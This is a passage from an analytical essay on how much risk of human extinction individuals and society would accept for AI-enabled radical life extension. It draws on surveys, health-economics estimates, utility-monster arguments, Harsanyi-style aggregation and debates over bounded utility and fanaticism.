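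One participant answered 80%, partly because AI might quickly solve ageing, poverty and factory farming. Most of the doom this participant had in mind was humanity surviving but losing control to AI, so the answer isn't a cutoff in the sense used here. A critic objected that choosing any such number amounts to deciding how many people to kill on average. Even a 0.01% risk of extinction would mean 800,000 expected deaths among eight billion people. Someone replied by asking about the billions who would die over the coming decades without AI.

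On the website *should we build asi*, visitors vote on whether to accept a 90% chance of utopia and a 10% chance of extinction. In the utopia, medicine cures all diseases, people live as long as they want and everyone is richer than today's richest person. A "yes" shows only that the highest extinction risk the voter would accept is at least 10%. That maximum could be 12% or 99%, and the voter might be attracted by the wealth rather than the longer life. A survey could distinguish these possibilities by changing the risk and the prize one at a time, for instance by offering lifespans of 200, 1,000 and then 10,000 years, as in the first table.

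Larger polls measure other attitudes to AI. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns to reduce risks from advanced AI, found that 30% of Americans think superhuman AI should never be developed. Some of them may accept only a low risk, while others may accept a high risk but believe the actual risk is higher still. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, in which 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. Nearly all of that group left AI off their list of the two most important issues. This is probably less because they tolerate an extremely high risk than because many of them don't expect extinction in the way they expect ordinary future events.

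### What the health-economics estimates measure

Health economists have come closer to measuring what extra years are worth. To estimate exponents like those behind Bostrom's curvature (0.65 to 0.85), an interviewer often asks respondents to imagine a coin toss. On heads they live another 40 years, and on tails they die at once. The interviewer then offers a shorter life for certain and adjusts its length until the respondent has no preference between the two.

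Someone who values all years equally has an indifference point of 20 certain years. An exponent of 0.85 puts that point at 17.7 years, 0.74 at 15.7 and 0.65 at 13.8. Applied to a 1,400-year life, the same exponents imply cutoffs of 95%, 93% and 90%. These cutoffs fall in a narrow range, but they assume that the curve keeps its shape for centuries.

Someone who values every year equally but discounts the future by 2.2% a year would give the same answer as someone with an exponent of 0.74: 15.7 certain years are worth as much as the coin toss for 40. If the coin toss offers 20 or 30 years instead, their answers differ by only about a year, which would be hard to detect in a survey. Yet the discounter's cutoff for 1,400 years is 41%, while the other person's is 93%. The discounter's cutoff is lower than Bostrom's discounting would suggest because the 40 years here are certain, while his are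 an average. Power functions may fit the survey answers better overall, but a good fit over a few decades is weak evidence about which cutoff is right for 1,400 years.

Respondents may settle for fewer than 20 years because they dislike risk or because they care less about distant years, and the coin toss can't separate the two. If an exponent estimated this way already includes some impatience, Bostrom counts that impatience twice by discounting the years before applying the exponent, which makes his cutoffs too low.

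### What people pay and give up

Behaviour might be more reliable evidence than answers to hypothetical questions. The clearest case is cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. In *my hobby running deranged surveys*, only 27% of respondents favoured being preserved, even if they could be revived a few decades later and live forever. Bostrom pointed out that few people sign up. A longevist who saw a 1% chance of waking up to a 1,400-year life should value the contract as much as 14 extra years, so the low number of sign-ups suggests either that longevists are rare or that most people think the chance is close to zero.

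Even signing up for cryonics doesn't reveal a person's cutoff. Cryonics begins after death, so the buyer risks money but none of their remaining years.

In the National Geographic poll, a third of people said they would give up alcohol for a safe treatment that added ten healthy years to their lives, 16% would delay retirement and 15% would give up their favourite food. Nearly a fifth would give up nothing. Someone with 40 years left who valued all years equally would accept a 20% risk of immediate death to gain ten more. A person who won't give up a favourite food for the same gain either values extra years much less or didn't take the question seriously. When told that new longevity treatments might cause cancer or uncontrolled cell growth, 48% wanted clinical trials to proceed only with extreme caution and 13% wanted them to proceed rapidly.

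Spending is an even less reliable guide, because it depends on wealth as well as desire. Suppose a man with $1 billion spends $2 million on staying young, and a nurse with savings of $20,000 spends $1,000. He spends 2,000 times as much, but gives up 0.2% of his wealth while she gives up 5% of hers. A total based on willingness to pay would still count his wish for a longer life 2,000 times as heavily as hers.

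Rich people's spending on longevity doesn't show that they would gamble to live longer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that as people get richer, they spend a larger share of their wealth on staying alive, including on reducing catastrophic risks. Society would therefore be more cautious if it could collect more of the wealth from advanced AI before the dangerous stage. This matches Jones's wealth-only model. But wealth also makes extra years more valuable, so it needn't make people more cautious when AI offers extra centuries of life.

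### Whose tolerance for risk decides

All this evidence concerns how people feel about their own lives. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) doubt that attitudes to individual death carry over to extinction. People who die can leave children behind, which partly offsets the loss, but nothing offsets the death of everybody. In their model in *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), having children softens the effect of individual mortality but not of extinction risk. A person might therefore accept a dangerous operation and refuse an equally dangerous AI project, even if the personal reward were the same. Jones's and Bostrom's main calculations don't allow for this difference.

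Growiec and Prettner also question whether the public's preferences will matter at all. They think a few people, such as political leaders and the heads of AI companies, will probably decide whether to deploy transformative AI, and that these people's careers and public appearances suggest "exceptionally low aversion to existential risk". Geopolitical rivalry and commercial competition might push these decision-makers toward greater risk. Growiec and Prettner call this a dictatorial way of aggregating preferences, and warn that humanity could act far more recklessly than its average or median member would.

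In their model, this could matter a great deal. They prefer a risk aversion above 1, in line with most estimates for individuals. At that level, a planner acting for everyone would pay a lot to avoid extinction and might give up transformative AI if the risk couldn't be eliminated. They use a risk aversion of 1 or less, which removes the ceiling on the utility of consumption, to represent a world in which unusually bold leaders partly determine the outcome. The gains from explosive growth can then outweigh the risk of extinction, though even this planner would pay to reduce that risk.

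Growiec and Prettner's claim about leaders is an impression, since they don't measure anyone's attitude to risk. They do point out that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have mentioned probabilities of doom of about 10–25% while their companies went on developing AI. But these men's cutoffs could be below 10%. An executive with a cutoff of 5% would go ahead if he believed that a rival would otherwise build the same AI with a 25% risk of catastrophe and that his own company could lower this to 20%, because stopping AI altogether isn't among his options.

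## How a few people can dominate the sum: the utility monster

Adding up everybody's utilities would take the decision away from AI executives and political leaders. But a few people with large enough utilities can still dominate the sum, even without running a company or holding office. Philosophers call this problem the utility monster, Robert Nozick's name for it.

### Nozick's monster and Parfit's reply

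In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick attacked utilitarianism, the view that the best choice is the one that produces the most total well-being. He imagined a "utility monster", a being that gains enormously more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Suppose a loaf of bread gives one unit of well-being to a hungry person and a hundred to the monster, which never gets full. A utilitarian would have to give the monster every loaf until everyone else had starved. Nozick found it unacceptable that utilitarianism seems to require that "we all be sacrificed in the monster's maw".

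Readers may object to the monster because utilitarianism demands such large sacrifices, or because taking people's food violates their rights. In *Negative Utility Monsters*, Richard Yetter Chappell points out that both objections apply to many other utilitarian verdicts. He thinks the monster is special because one individual's interests override everyone else's.

The philosopher Derek Parfit doubted that anyone can imagine a utility monster. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) describes several billion people on starvation rations, and a small fraction of the monster's hoard would relieve their misery. For total utility to be highest when the monster keeps everything, its life must be millions of times as much worth living as any human life we know. Parfit compares this gap to the one between the best human lives and those of barely conscious creatures such as oysters. He adds that if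 people could imagine this godlike being, they might become less sure of their right to equality with it.

Parfit became more skeptical about using the utility monster to test moral principles. In 1984 he called it a "deep impossibility", meaning that it would require a major change in the laws of nature, but conceded that even such a case can partly test a principle. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit (1986) says that nobody can test a principle with a case they cannot imagine. The earlier position seems easier to defend, because a principle about adding up well-being applies to large numbers even if nobody can picture what they stand for.

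Parfit also described a utility monster that people can imagine. It is an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living, with nothing in them but "muzak and potatoes". If the population is large enough, its total happiness exceeds that of ten billion people with excellent lives. Anyone can imagine one life that is barely worth living, and then imagine a great many of them.

### More years are easier to imagine than more bliss

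A life of 1,400 years is 35 times as long as the 40 years an average person has left. If each year is about as good as a year now, and the years simply add up, such a life contains 35 times as much of whatever makes life worth living as those 40 years do. We can imagine this without imagining any pleasure beyond human experience.

Chappell considers this repair but doubts that later years add as much value as earlier ones. He thinks it would be irrational to give up 50 guaranteed good years for an even chance of 100 good years or instant death. He reasons that much of what makes a life go well comes from a few central projects. A normal lifespan is long enough to complete them, so further years are a minor bonus.

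Refusing that gamble shows only that the second 50 years are worth less than the first. Bostrom's curve also implies refusing it, yet on that curve 1,400 years are still worth about 14 times as much as 40. To rule out monsters of duration altogether, Chappell would have to make the stronger claim that the value of extra years levels off.

### Super-beneficiaries

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that AI could turn Nozick's thought experiment into a practical problem. Because they consider the term "utility monster" pejorative, they use "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They list nine ways in which a conscious computer program might become one or contribute to a population with similar claims to resources.

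One of these ways is speed. Computer hardware switches millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind might think thousands of times faster than a human. At a thousand times human speed, it would live through 1,400 years in about 17 months. Its pleasures might also be more intense. Shulman and Bostrom point out that an animal can lose all its future offspring by staying in a fire for a few moments, but can't gain nearly as much from a single meal, so natural selection would tend to make the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. A designer of minds would not have to keep that imbalance. If they are right, we may struggle to imagine a much better life more because of how we evolved than because of any limit on how good a life can be.

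Shulman and Bostrom also argue that rejecting utilitarianism doesn't remove the difficulty. Many non-utilitarians think a government should direct aid to those who need it most or would benefit most. If the same amount of money could buy a day of life for a human or a year for a digital mind, a fund distributed by benefit would go mostly to the digital minds.

The forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that the paper conflates populations with individuals. Digital minds that copy themselves quickly may together outweigh humanity, but this doesn't mean that any single copy outweighs a human being. The objection is fair, and the distinction matters for longevists because each of them would have to outweigh other people as an individual, as Nozick's monster does.

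Shulman and Bostrom's list also includes preferences of superhuman strength, the item closest to the longevists' case. They call such preferences more problematic than the other items because choices alone don't put different people's preferences on a common scale. An unnormalized sum takes each person's scale as given.

### Society's cutoff is a weighted average

Society goes ahead with the AI transition when the total expected utility of doing so exceeds the total utility of the status quo. The algebra is the same as for one person, with everyone's utilities added up:

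society's cutoff = (total success − total status quo) ÷ (total success − total catastrophe)

The bottom of this fraction is the sum of everyone's utility ranges. The top is the sum of what each person stands to gain, from status quo to success. A person's cutoff is their gain divided by their range, so their gain equals their cutoff multiplied by their range. Substituting this gives:

society's cutoff = sum of (cutoff × range) ÷ sum of ranges

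Society's cutoff is therefore the average of the individual cutoffs, weighted by each person's range. This assumes that everyone agrees on the risk and that the aggregator gives everyone the same Harsanyi weight.

An average lies between its lowest and highest values, so however large the longevists' utilities become, society will never accept a risk that every member would refuse. The result satisfies ex ante Pareto, so nobody can object that a utility monster breaks Harsanyi's conditions.

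A person with a large utility range changes society's cutoff only if their own cutoff differs from other people's. For example, someone who values the status quo at 800,000 and success at 1,000,000 has a cutoff of 20%. If ten such people joined a society in which everyone else's cutoff was also 20%, they could make up nearly all of the total utility, but society's cutoff would still be 20%.

### Ten longevists among a thousand people

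Imagine a society of 1,000 people who all give catastrophe a utility of 0 and the status quo a utility of 40, one for each year they expect to live. Of these, 990 give success a utility of 50, because they value a life lasting centuries only a quarter more than an ordinary one. Their cutoff is (50 − 40) ÷ 50, or 20%. The other 10 are longevists, who value every year equally and give success a utility of 1,400, so their cutoff is about 97%.

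The status quo has a total utility of 40,000. Success has a total utility of 990 × 50 + 10 × 1,400 = 63,500. Society's cutoff is therefore 23,500 ÷ 63,500, or 37%. The longevists are 1% of the population but account for 22% of the total range, which raises the cutoff from 20% to 37%.

Suppose the actual risk of catastrophe is 30%. For each of the 990, going ahead has an expected utility of 0.7 × 50 = 35, which is 5 less than they have now, so together they lose 4,950. Each longevist expects 0.7 × 1,400 = 980 and gains 940, or 9,400 for all ten. The total gain is larger than the total loss, so society goes ahead, although 99% of its members would vote against it.

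The effect is far greater if longevists give success a utility of 1 million, perhaps because they hope for a million years of life:

| Longevists per 1,000 people | Society's cutoff if success is worth 1,400 to them | Society's cutoff if success is worth 1 million to them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 22% | 96.2% |
| 10 | 37% | 99.6% |
| 100 | 78% | 99.96% |

A longevist for whom success is worth 1,400 accepts any risk up to 97.1%, and one for whom it is worth a million accepts any risk up to 99.996%. The two would be hard to tell apart in a survey or from the gambles they take, yet replacing the first kind with the second raises society's cutoff from 37% to 99.6%. Lowering the value of success also changes society's cutoff more than the longevists' own. If they valued years according to Bostrom's curve, with the status quo still at 40, their own cutoff would fall from 97% to 93%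 and society's from 37% to 27%.

A small minority of longevists could be enough to make society accept a 50% chance of catastrophe. Society's cutoff reaches 50% when the average utility of success is 80, twice the utility of the status quo. If success is worth 1,400 to each longevist, they would have to make up about 2.2% of the population. One in fifteen of the 33% who would take Barnett and Helphrey's pill would be enough. If success is worth a million to each longevist, about 1 person in 33,000 would be enough, or some 240,000 people worldwide.

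Parfit's reply still works against a single monster. For one longevist to raise the cutoff for eight billion people to 50%, success would have to be worth about 240 billion to them. At one unit per year, this is a life some 17 times as long as the universe has existed, which is about as hard to imagine as Parfit's superhuman bliss. But the cutoff depends on the longevists' total utility, so 240,000 people who each value success at a million would have the same effect. If longevists make up 2.2% of the population, each needs only the 1,400 years that Bostrom describes.

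### Where the longevists' extra weight comes from

After success, all 1,000 people, longevists included, can expect to live 1,400 years. If society added up happiness and everyone enjoyed those years equally, each person would count the same, and society's cutoff would be 97% even with no longevists. A utilitarian who cares only about happiness would say the 990 underestimate how much good a long life would do them.

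The longevists dominate only when society adds up preferences, and the result then depends on the convention used to scale people's utilities. The example assumes that 40 more years of ordinary life are worth the same to everybody. Dividing all the longevists' utilities by 136 would not change any of their choices, but it would lower society's cutoff from 37% to 20.2%. Success would then be worth 10.3 to them and the status quo 0.3, so they would gain 10 from success, the same as everyone else, but would place very little value on the life they have now.

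### How the case differs from Nozick's

Nozick's monster takes what other people have, so they are certain to lose and get nothing back. The longevists instead push society into a gamble in which their own lives are also at stake. If the gamble pays off, everyone is better off than before. At a 30% risk, each of the 990 has a 70% chance of ending up with a utility of 50 instead of 40.

The longevists' case is also worse than Nozick's because society cannot divide the gamble as it could divide resources. Shulman and Bostrom recommend a compromise that gives super-beneficiaries 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01%. This would be almost as good for total well-being as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. If, as they expect, digital minds create astronomical wealth, humans might find the compromise more than 90% as desirable as keeping everything themselves. But a risk of extinction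 is the same for everyone, so society cannot expose only the 10 longevists to a 90% risk and leave the others at 10%.

But it can choose a later date, which may bring the two groups closer together. If the risk falls by 10% a year, longevists of average mortality would wait until it reached about 18.6%. The 990 would also rather accept that risk than never have AI, though they might prefer to wait longer. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the same longevists would want to launch immediately at any risk up to about 69%, far above the 20% the rest would accept. The two groups therefore disagree most when safety research is slow.

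The gamble may also benefit AI systems that don't exist yet. *Suicidal Compassion*, a September 2026 commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that utilitarians working at AI companies might accept a risk of human extinction for the sake of future machines capable of far more well-being than people. It calls the 0.01% in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise a terrarium, and expresses doubt that anyone could control the outcome precisely enough to guarantee even that.

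The commentary relies partly on researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior. It cites no survey to support the estimate. Its proposed remedy, blocking such people's influence within AI companies, wouldn't help with the longevists in the example. They don't work for AI companies, and they dominate the decision because society counts everybody's preferences.

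### The mirror case

Someone can also widen their utility range by giving catastrophe an extremely low value. Suppose ten people agree with the other 990 that the status quo is worth 40 and success is worth 50, but give everyone's death a utility of −1 million instead of 0. They think it would be far worse than their own death, perhaps because they care deeply about future generations. Each of them would refuse a risk above 0.001%. Because their ranges are so wide, society's cutoff falls from 20% to 0.1%, which in practice probably means stopping AI altogether.

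| The ten unusual people | Their own cutoff | Society's cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| None (everyone is ordinary) | 20% | 20% |
| Success is worth 1,400 | 97% | 37% |
| Success is worth 1 million | 99.996% | 99.6% |
| Catastrophe is worth −1,350 | 0.7% | 15.7% |
| Catastrophe is worth −1 million | 0.001% | 0.1% |

In the second and fourth rows, the ten people have the same range of 1,400, but the longevists raise society's cutoff by 17 points while the cautious group lowers it by only about 4. This is because the majority's cutoff of 20% is much closer to 0% than to 97%. If most people would accept an 80% risk, the cautious group would have the larger effect.

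Some people who resent the longevists may feel more sympathy for these ten. Chappell noticed a similar difference when he changed Nozick's example to a "Negative Utility Monster", a being who cannot die and suffers terribly at every moment. A resource that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare this being a year of agony. Chappell thinks it would plausibly be right to give it every resource nobody yet owns, and defensible even to sacrifice everyone for it if humanity had only a few years left anyway. He also relies on Parfit's view that the badness of suffering has no plausible ceiling, so extreme negative utilities are easier to accept than extreme positive ones.

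One of Chappell's explanations for the difference is that people give priority to whoever is worst off. That doesn't help the extinction-averse group, who are no worse off than anyone else today and would be no worse off than anyone else after a catastrophe. A better argument for them is that they are concerned for humanity as a whole, while the longevists want something for themselves. But concern for something larger than oneself does not always favour caution. AI Frontiers quotes the computer scientist Rich Sutton as saying that extinction would be acceptable to him if humans were really holding the universe back. Someone who believed they were might give catastrophe a higher utility than the status quo, and would then go ahead at any risk.

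A society could easily contain both groups. If 10 longevists value success at 1 million, 10 cautious people value catastrophe at −1 million, and the other 980 people are ordinary, society's cutoff is about 50%. The 980 have only about 0.2% of the total range, so their views barely affect the cutoff. If the cautious group changed its figure to −10 million, the cutoff would fall to 9%.

Harsanyi's theorem assumes continuity, so it doesn't cover a society that includes someone who would risk death for any chance of a long life, however small. *Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making* represents such a preference by giving the long life an infinite utility. If society added up the utilities anyway, one such person among eight billion would raise its cutoff to 100%, and one who considered extinction infinitely bad would lower it to 0%. If society included both, the formula would divide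 infinity by infinity and give no answer.

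## Bounding: whether the value of one life has an upper limit

A few people can dominate the sum only if they value a longer life enormously more than others do. One way to prevent this is to hold that a person's utility from a longer life is bounded, meaning that it never exceeds some fixed number, however many years the person lives.

Diminishing returns alone, as on Bostrom's curve, don't create a bound. A simple formula that does have one is

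utility = 100 × (1 − e^(−L ÷ 100))

where L is the number of years still to come and e is about 2.718. The first year adds about 1 unit, the hundredth adds 0.37 and the five-hundredth adds less than 0.01, so the total gets ever closer to 100 without reaching it. Somebody with these preferences and 40 certain years ahead would accept a 67% risk of death for an endless life, while a longevist would accept any risk short of certainty. (Discounting each year at 1% produces the same formula, but a limit can have other sources.)

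### Boredom, full cups and oysters

The best-known argument that life runs out of value comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. In 1973 he published an essay about Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek, who has taken an elixir and has been 42 years old for three centuries. Everything now bores her, so she refuses to take the elixir again and dies. Williams thought this boredom would eventually reach anyone whose character stayed the same, because people go on living for particular desires, such as finishing a piece of work or seeing a child grow up, and would in time exhaust them. If her character instead changed so much that new desires kept replacing the old ones, it would be unclear why the woman who first took the elixir should care about the person she would become.

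Advocates of life extension usually answer that more years mean more time for friendship, love and creative work. In *Life in Over-abundance*, Bhattacharya and Simpson (2014) report the bioethicist John Harris's reply to the worry about a changing character. A blind woman who regains her sight may change in important ways and come to value quite different things, but that doesn't make it irrational for her to want to see. Bhattacharya and Simpson also mention that patients would probably have to repeat any life-extending treatment at intervals, so anyone who tired of living longer could stop the treatment and age normally.

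People could choose to end their lives once they were bored, so boredom can't make the offer of a long life worse than the offer of a shorter one. But the value of a longer life might still stop rising. If boredom always set in after 300 good years, the chance to live forever would be worth exactly 300 good years. Even with that limit, someone with 40 years left who valued each good year equally would have a cutoff of 1 − 40 ÷ 300, or 87%. Williams's argument would therefore greatly lower longevists' cutoffs only if boredom came early.

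The view Bostrom calls "full cup" puts the limit much lower. It holds that dying before about seventy is bad, but that living much longer adds little. Bostrom distinguishes it from the "fair innings" argument in medical ethics, which says that people who would otherwise die young should get priority for treatment because they would miss their fair share of life. If most people lived to 500, a fair innings would presumably lengthen to match, but the full cup view would still put the limit at about seventy.

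Taken strictly, the full-cup view has odd results for the AI decision. Consider a woman of 30 who has an 80% chance of reaching seventy and will otherwise die at 50. She can expect 36 years that count, and success would give her all 40, so her cutoff is 1 − 36 ÷ 40, or 10%. A man of 75 gains nothing from success and loses nothing in a catastrophe, so his utility range is zero and an unnormalized sum ignores him. Bostrom also concludes that the view would favour a much later launch, because the young would have the most to lose and the old would have very little. He adds that people could still gain a better quality of life. If life after success were twice as good, the woman's cutoff would rise to 55%.

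His main objection is that the full-cup view confuses age with frailty. Many old people today have several illnesses at once, or are lonely, in pain or afraid of being a burden, so it isn't surprising if they don't want decades more of that. Their reluctance is weak evidence about the value of an eightieth year in a youthful body, among friends who also expect to live on. Bostrom also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The people who would make decisions on their behalf overestimated how much time they would give up, and the patients who were still alive a year later were willing to give up even less.

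The study is evidence against the view that the cup of life is full at seventy, since patients with nothing to gain from more life would hardly mind losing a few months. But the patients were asked about only a single year, and someone can value this year and the next very highly and still think the value of a thousand more is limited. The study also suggests that frailty doesn't fully explain the full-cup intuition, because these patients were ill and still wanted to live.

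Philosophers have also compared short, rich lives with long, dull ones. In the 1920s J. M. E. McTaggart imagined a creature with barely more consciousness than an oyster, whose life contains slightly more pleasure than pain. If value simply adds up over time, such a life would be better than the richest human life if it lasted long enough. McTaggart accepted that conclusion, although he expected some moralists to find it repugnant. Parfit, by contrast, judged in 1986 that a "Century of Ecstasy", a hundred years of extremely high quality, would be better than a "Drab Eternity", an endless life containing only muzak and potatoes.

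Anyone who shares Parfit's judgement has to explain why endless mild pleasure has only limited value, and a bound is one explanation. But the same bound needn't apply to the best things in life. A longevist could agree that a century of ecstasy is better than an eternity of muzak and still hold that two centuries of ecstasy are twice as good as one. People hope that success with AI will bring long lives of high quality, so the oyster example is little help in deciding how much risk to take for it.

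### Agar on the fear of death

The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues in *Humanity's End* (2010) that very long lives would be worse than they sound. Medicine that stopped ageing would not stop accidents, and a fatal accident would deprive its victim of centuries of life. Agar thinks the fear of death might "completely dominate" people's lives. For us, he reasons, a pleasant evening at the cinema easily outweighs the tiny chance of a fatal crash on the drive there, but for somebody with far more life to lose, the film would have to be over a hundred times better. He predicts that such people would give up swimming, climbing and skiing and retreat into virtual worlds. He also quotes Aubrey de Grey, a leading advocate of life extension, who expects driving to become illegal once medicine has cured ageing.

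Suppose the drive carries a one-in-ten-million risk of death. Someone with 40 years left loses about two minutes of expected life, and someone with 1,400 years left loses about 74 minutes. That is a noticeable loss for the sake of a film, but perhaps not enough to keep someone at home. The argument also depends on distant years keeping their full value. Under the bounded formula above, someone with 1,400 years left has only about three times as much to lose as someone with 40, so Agar's prediction fits longevists better than people whose utility levels off.

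Bhattacharya and Simpson reply that people don't respond to remote risks the way Agar assumes. If they did, the young would be the most cautious, because they have the most years to lose. Instead, people become less willing to take risks as they grow older. Most drivers believe they are safer than average. Few people know whether a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying is large or small, and they tend to ignore it. De Grey told one of the two that the fear of death was among his greatest worries about ending ageing, but they see no reason to expect most people to share his preoccupation.

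They also doubt that a perfectly rational person would stay at home. The film would have to improve in proportion to lifespan only if going out today were barely worth the risk, and for most people the benefit far outweighs it. Hiding indoors for centuries would waste much of what makes a long life worth having. Anyone who found the anxiety unbearable could stop the treatment.

These replies seem right about cinema trips, but they don't show how people should respond to a 30% risk of catastrophe, which is not remote. Even if Agar were right, his argument would hardly change the gamble on AI. If fear halved the value of every year after success, 1,400 years would be worth 700, and the longevist's cutoff would fall from 97% to 94%.

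### Gambles that trap people without a limit

Decision theorists have a different reason to want a bound. People with unbounded utilities make strange choices when a gamble has no largest prize. The classic example is the St Petersburg gamble, which a comment under the forum post *Utilitarianism is irrational or self undermining* restates in lifespans. You have a 1/2 chance of living 2 years, a 1/4 chance of living 4 years, a 1/8 chance of living 8 years, and so on without end. Each possibility adds one year to your expected lifespan, so the total is infinite, although you are certain to die after a finite time. A longevist with 1,400 guaranteed years should exchange them for this gamble, even though her chance of living longer would be only 1 in 1,024.

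Such a gamble is worth more to her than anything she could get from it. *Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) shows how preferences like this can lead to a sure loss. Lin values money the way longevists value years, and she holds a St Petersburg ticket that pays in dollars. A stranger offers her $100 plus a ticket to a separate but identical gamble in exchange for hers, so she spends $50 on a ride to his house. On the porch she learns that his ticket has paid $16. Her own unplayed ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she refuses the swap and goes home $50 poorer. She would have refused whatever his ticket had paid, and she could have foreseen this before she left.

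Lin has broken a generalized version of a standard rule of decision theory, which is that if you would prefer one option whatever the answer to some question, you should prefer it before you know the answer. Most decision theorists accept the rule for questions with finitely many answers. Russell and Isaacs argue that the usual reasons for it apply equally well when there are infinitely many answers, as there are for Lin.

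A bounded utility would let Lin avoid her mistake, but Russell and Isaacs show that she doesn't strictly need one. Her preferences need only contain no infinite series of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the one before. This weaker condition allows one outcome to be infinitely better than another. Someone could therefore cap the value of all finite lives and still regard an endless life as infinitely better than any of them. That person would avoid Lin's mistake, but would also accept any risk short of certainty for a chance to live forever.

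Unbounded utilities also commit people to taking extreme long shots. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine somebody on their deathbed to whom God gives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that has a 99.9% chance of giving them 10 years. Each further swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by another 0.1%, so each looks worth taking. After 50,000 swaps, the person has a ticket that promises 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and they die that night.

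Beckstead and Thomas prove that every way of ranking gambles has at least one of three unwelcome features:

- It is reckless, so that any certain good is worth giving up for a tiny chance of some sufficiently large prize.
- It is timid, so that in some cases no increase in the prize, however large, justifies a tiny extra risk.
- It is non-transitive, so that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

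For people who maximize expected utility, being reckless amounts to having unbounded utility. If the chance of winning is one in a million, they will take the gamble for a prize more than a million times as good as what they already have, and without a bound such a prize always exists. The longevist therefore makes all 50,000 swaps. Someone with the bounded formula makes three and refuses the fourth, because going from 1,000 years to 10,000 isn't worth an extra 0.1% risk.

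Reckless people also become obsessed with infinity. If they would give up any guaranteed lifespan for a tiny chance of some very long finite life, they should be at least as keen on the same chance of an endless one. Beckstead and Thomas find this troubling even when it does not change behaviour. Such a person's main reason not to smoke might be to improve the odds of surviving until someone discovers how to provide infinite value, with lung cancer a relatively minor consideration.

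### What a limit costs

Some philosophers accept recklessness, which they often call fanaticism, because they think the alternatives are worse. The forum post *Introduction to Expected Value Fanaticism* describes a potion that will almost certainly kill you but has a one in a billion chance of giving you a happy life of a trillion years. That is 1,000 expected years, so a longevist with 40 years left should drink it. The post concedes that this seems crazy but says the arguments for it are very good.

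Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* gives the fullest defence, though it is about moral value in general. He argues that people who reject fanaticism must turn down trade-offs that look attractive, and must either rank gambles with the same structure inconsistently or let absurdly small differences in probability decide their rankings. He also argues that their rankings will depend on remote events they can't affect, including events in ancient Egypt, and that they will often fail to rank gambles the way they know they would if they learned more.

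The complaint about ancient Egypt has an equivalent within a single life. Suppose the ceiling applies to the value of a person's whole life, and a man doesn't know whether he has lived for 50 years or for 1,000, most of which he has forgotten. His next 40 years will be the same either way, but under the bounded formula they add about 1/13,000 as much to society's total if the forgotten centuries were real. Russell, among others, criticizes the argument from remote events in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, and Wilkinson defends its premises against him in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

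The cost of a limit is clearest for people who can already expect a long life. These are the highest risks of immediate death that someone with the bounded formula would accept for an endless life:

| Years already assured | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 40 | 67% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 200 | 14% |
| 500 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% |

If an endless life has a utility of 100, a 99% chance of one has an expected utility of 99. Someone assured of 500 years, which have a utility of 99.3, would therefore refuse even a 1% risk of death for an endless life. Her refusal may simply be prudent, but many people would think eternity worth a 1% risk, which a healthy 20-year-old runs over about 14 years of ordinary life.

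Beckstead and Thomas construct a stranger case, a choice between two gambles on a coin toss. On heads, the first gives 10^10 years of happy life and the second gives 10^80. On tails, the first gives an hour of misery and the second gives an hour and one second. If the value of 10^10 happy years is already extremely close to the limit, the extra second of misery outweighs all the additional years, and the first gamble is better. Beckstead and Thomas consider this degree of risk aversion implausible. They doubt that the value of extra happy years is bounded at all, though they find a bound more plausible for years than for other goods, such as the number of lives saved.

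Vann McGee, a philosopher quoted by Russell and Isaacs, makes a similar point. If utility is bounded, you should give up a thousand years of utter happiness for a Snickers bar today, provided those years start far enough in the future. Under the bounded formula, if the bar is worth as much as one hour of life now, the thousand years would have to start about 1,370 years from now. Russell and Isaacs note that McGee assumes the bar adds the same utility however long and happy the rest of your life will be.

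Russell and Isaacs are more impressed by the case of Methuselah, who would give up a dollar for any chance, however small, of a sufficiently long extension to his life. His preferences seem sensible, but only an unbounded utility function can represent them, and having one would expose him to losses like Lin's. Russell and Isaacs say they aren't sure what to think.

Someone who believes the value of her life has a limit may still have to choose as if it had none. A woman might be 99% confident that the bounded formula describes her good and 1% confident that every year counts equally. Beckstead and Thomas apply Harsanyi's theorem to this kind of uncertainty, putting views in place of people. If she handles her uncertainty by maximizing expected utility, and prefers whatever all the views she takes seriously prefer, then her overall utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. Because one of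 the utilities in that sum has no limit, neither does the sum. If the weights are her levels of confidence and both scales start at one unit a year, her cutoff for a million-year life is 99.7%, compared with 67% if she were certain of the bounded formula. She could avoid this by acting only on the view she finds most likely, but she would then give up the principle that views she thinks improbable should count when the others are indifferent.

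### The thousand people again

Suppose success now brings endless life to the society of 1,000 people. As before, 990 of them value the status quo at 40 and success at 50, and ten are longevists. Without a bound, a single longevist is enough to raise society's cutoff to 100%. Now suppose instead that each longevist's utility rises by one unit a year until it reaches a ceiling:

| Longevists' ceiling | Their own cutoff | Society's cutoff |
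|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 99.6% | 73% |
| 1 million | 99.996% | 99.6% |

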